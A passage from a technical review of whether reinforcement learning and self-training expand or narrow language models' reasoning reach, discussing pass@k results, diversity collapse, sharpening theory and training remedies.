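ProRL therefore didn't extend the model's overall reach in mathematics. Yang didn't test the puzzles on which ProRL's claim to new abilities is strongest. The two 7B models show that a crossing isn't inevitable, at least up to 128 samples. Yang also rechecked four of the models behind the original finding. All four visibly crossed, but none of the crossings was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With about 1,000 problems, the test often misses small losses, so those crossings may still be real.

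Although the ProRL model solved fewer problems overall than the original, it also solved some that the original never did. Yang reports 33 problems that the original model solved at least once and the ProRL model never did. Together with the change in pass@128, this implies that only the ProRL model solved about 11 others. Some of these differences must be chance, since a model with r = 1/128 fails all of 128 attempts 37% of the time, but chance doesn't explain all of them. The original model solved two AIME problems 14 times each in 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On the lost problems, the trained models usually finished their answers normally and kept giving the same wrong one.

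*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives further evidence that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) produces some new successes but more losses. Early in training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began solving some problems it had failed in all of 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before. The losses kept growing after pass@1 had stopped improving. On two harder tests, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

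Researchers therefore disagree about how long to train. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that many runs stop after a few hundred steps, too early for new reasoning to develop. Longer training could develop it only if the model's outputs stay varied enough for it to find something new. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. If so, the loss for the two 7B models either was too small for Yang to detect or would appear only beyond 128 samples.

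### How greater reliability can become a new ability

The distinction between adding abilities and making existing ones reliable is less clear for problems with many steps. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is under 1%. If training on easier problems raises the rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. It can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned a new kind of step.

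*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this obstacle the multiplicative barrier and argues that reinforcement learning overcomes it by improving skills the model already has. Abdulsalam and colleagues' GRPO model may be an example, since within 16 attempts it solved problems at levels where the original model had failed in 1,024.

This argument doesn't require a policy gradient. STaR's supervised loop taught GPT-J to add numbers of up to five digits, which takes this kind of chain of small steps. Its researchers didn't measure pass@k at a large k, so we don't know how rare the correct answers were at the start. Strozzi writes that a loop trained only on confirmed programs cannot go beyond the starting model's reach, even in principle. That seems too strong, because training on one problem can make steps more reliable in another.

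### Whether the limit comes from the loss or the samples

Since the pattern appears under both supervised training and reinforcement learning, the supervised loss is unlikely to be its main cause. Neither method can directly strengthen an answer that the model never writes. For a question with r = 0.00001, even 20 passes with eight attempts each would produce a correct answer only 0.16% of the time. Any progress on that question has to come from training on other questions.

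Training on answers from another source can remove this limit, even with the same loss. Yue and colleagues tested a 7B model trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and it beat the original model at every k. Yang found a similar result in a controlled comparison of models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, tested on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 samples per problem. Four GRPO models fell behind the original at around 200 samples, though the result was statistically reliable for only one of them. A model trained by SFT on 1,405 reference solutions stayed ahead of the original throughout and solved 24 more problems at k = 4,096. However, its pass@1 rose by only 12 points, compared with 23 for the GRPO models.

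The SFT model also kept more variety than the GRPO models, averaging 8.6 different final answers per problem compared with their 4 or so. The original model averaged 18.2. This shows that maximum likelihood doesn't have to reduce a model's reach, but not that supervised self-training would do as well, because the SFT model learned from solutions that others had written. A run with the same SFT settings on the model's own correct answers would have separated the effect of the training method from that of the solutions' source.

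### Self-improvement as sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of what a model can gain from training on its own samples when nothing outside the model checks them. Such training can't create information that the model lacks, but it can make the information it has easier to use, because a model can often recognise a good answer more easily than it can produce one. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening.

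One simple measure of a good answer is the total probability the model gives it. Computing this for a finished answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer among all possible ones can be extremely hard. One supervised method draws many answers to each question, keeps the most probable one, and fine-tunes the model on those. The fine-tuned model then produces in one sample the kind of answer that previously took many samples to find.

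How many samples this takes depends on the coverage coefficient:

C = average over questions of 1 / p(best answer)

where p is the original model's probability and "best" means most probable. A few hard questions can dominate the average. If the best answer has a probability of 0.1 on nine questions and 0.0001 on the tenth, C is 1,009. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the original model and scores those samples needs a number of samples at least proportional to C. SFT comes close to this minimum, so within that setting a different loss can't help much.

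Reinforcement learning can avoid the requirement in favourable cases, but only by exploring deliberately. The method in the proof gives the model an exploration bonus and draws new samples as the model changes. GRPO also draws new samples but has no exploration bonus, so the result isn't an argument for GRPO over SFT.

According to the theory, the trained model gives its own most probable answer, which isn't always correct. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, picking the most probable of 50 answers often beat choosing the most probable token at each step, and fine-tuning on the picked answers kept some of the benefit. This fine-tuning would also strengthen confident mistakes, as would other training on unchecked answers. An external verifier prevents that, but the model still has to write a correct answer first, which takes about 1/r attempts if each is correct with probability r.

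*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model's own judgement adds to its accuracy. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers the model accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers. If 40% of a model's answers are correct, but 55% of those it accepts are, the gap is 15 points, and training on the accepted answers could raise accuracy by about that much. Small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B solved some mathematics questions, but their gap on these questions was zero or negative with nearly every way of asking for a judgement. With some ways of asking, the gap, adjusted for each model's room for improvement, grew with pre-training compute.

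When they repeated the loop, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, regardless of the model's size. The model could no longer tell its good answers from its bad ones well enough to learn from the difference. Strozzi's loop used an exact checker, which can't fail this way, so it must have slowed for other reasons, such as a shortage of newly solved tasks.

### Losing variety over rounds

Small datasets distort the proportions of different correct answers, and rare methods are the most likely to be lost. Suppose 5% of a model's correct answers to a question use an unusual method. A dataset with four correct answers per question will omit that method 81% of the time, and training on it then makes the method rarer. Song and colleagues found that the effective variety of a model's answers shrank over repeated rounds of training.

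Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the original model's, but its pass@k was still lower. Yang gave the ProRL model the opening of a correct solution to each of nine problems it no longer solved after training. With 512 tokens of the solution, it succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts, and even with 4,096 tokens it succeeded in only 17%.

It is better to prevent the loss of diversity during training. *Scaling Up RL* recommends adding a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, regularly replacing that reference with a recent copy of the model being trained, and loosening the limit on how much the probability of unlikely tokens can rise. Raising the sampling temperature during training only delayed the fall in entropy. Strozzi mentions another remedy from earlier work, averaging the parameters of different versions of the model.

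*Understanding Diversity Collapse* focuses on the choice of training questions. A question with r = 1/8 already has a pass@256 of almost 100%, so further training on it can't expand the range of questions the model can solve, but can still make its answers less varied. One remedy is to skip questions that the model solves in at least six of eight attempts. On MinervaMath, a set of science and mathematics problems, this raised pass@256 from 77.9% to 80.8%, close to the original model's 80.9%, but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 35.0%. Stopping after five passes through the data instead of 20 brought pass@256 to 79.4% and pass@1 to 36.0%. These runs also penalised wrong answers, but a developer could make either change to rejection fine-tuning (RFT).

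RFT can't use the paper's main method, which gives questions that the model failed in all eight attempts nearly three times the weight of those it solved once. The failed questions have no correct answers to train on, so training on them can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. This method matched or beat the original model's pass@256 on all four tests, while ordinary GRPO fell below the original model's score on MATH-500 and AIME 2025. Xiong and colleagues got their biggest improvement by leaving out questions the model never answered correctly, but they measured single attempts.

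*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise found that most of its method's advantage came from not losing problems that the original model could sometimes solve. A developer with a reliable verifier can also keep the original model and sample from both. In Yang's test, taking 128 answers from each model would have solved about 11 problems that the original model missed, as well as the 33 that the ProRL model had lost.
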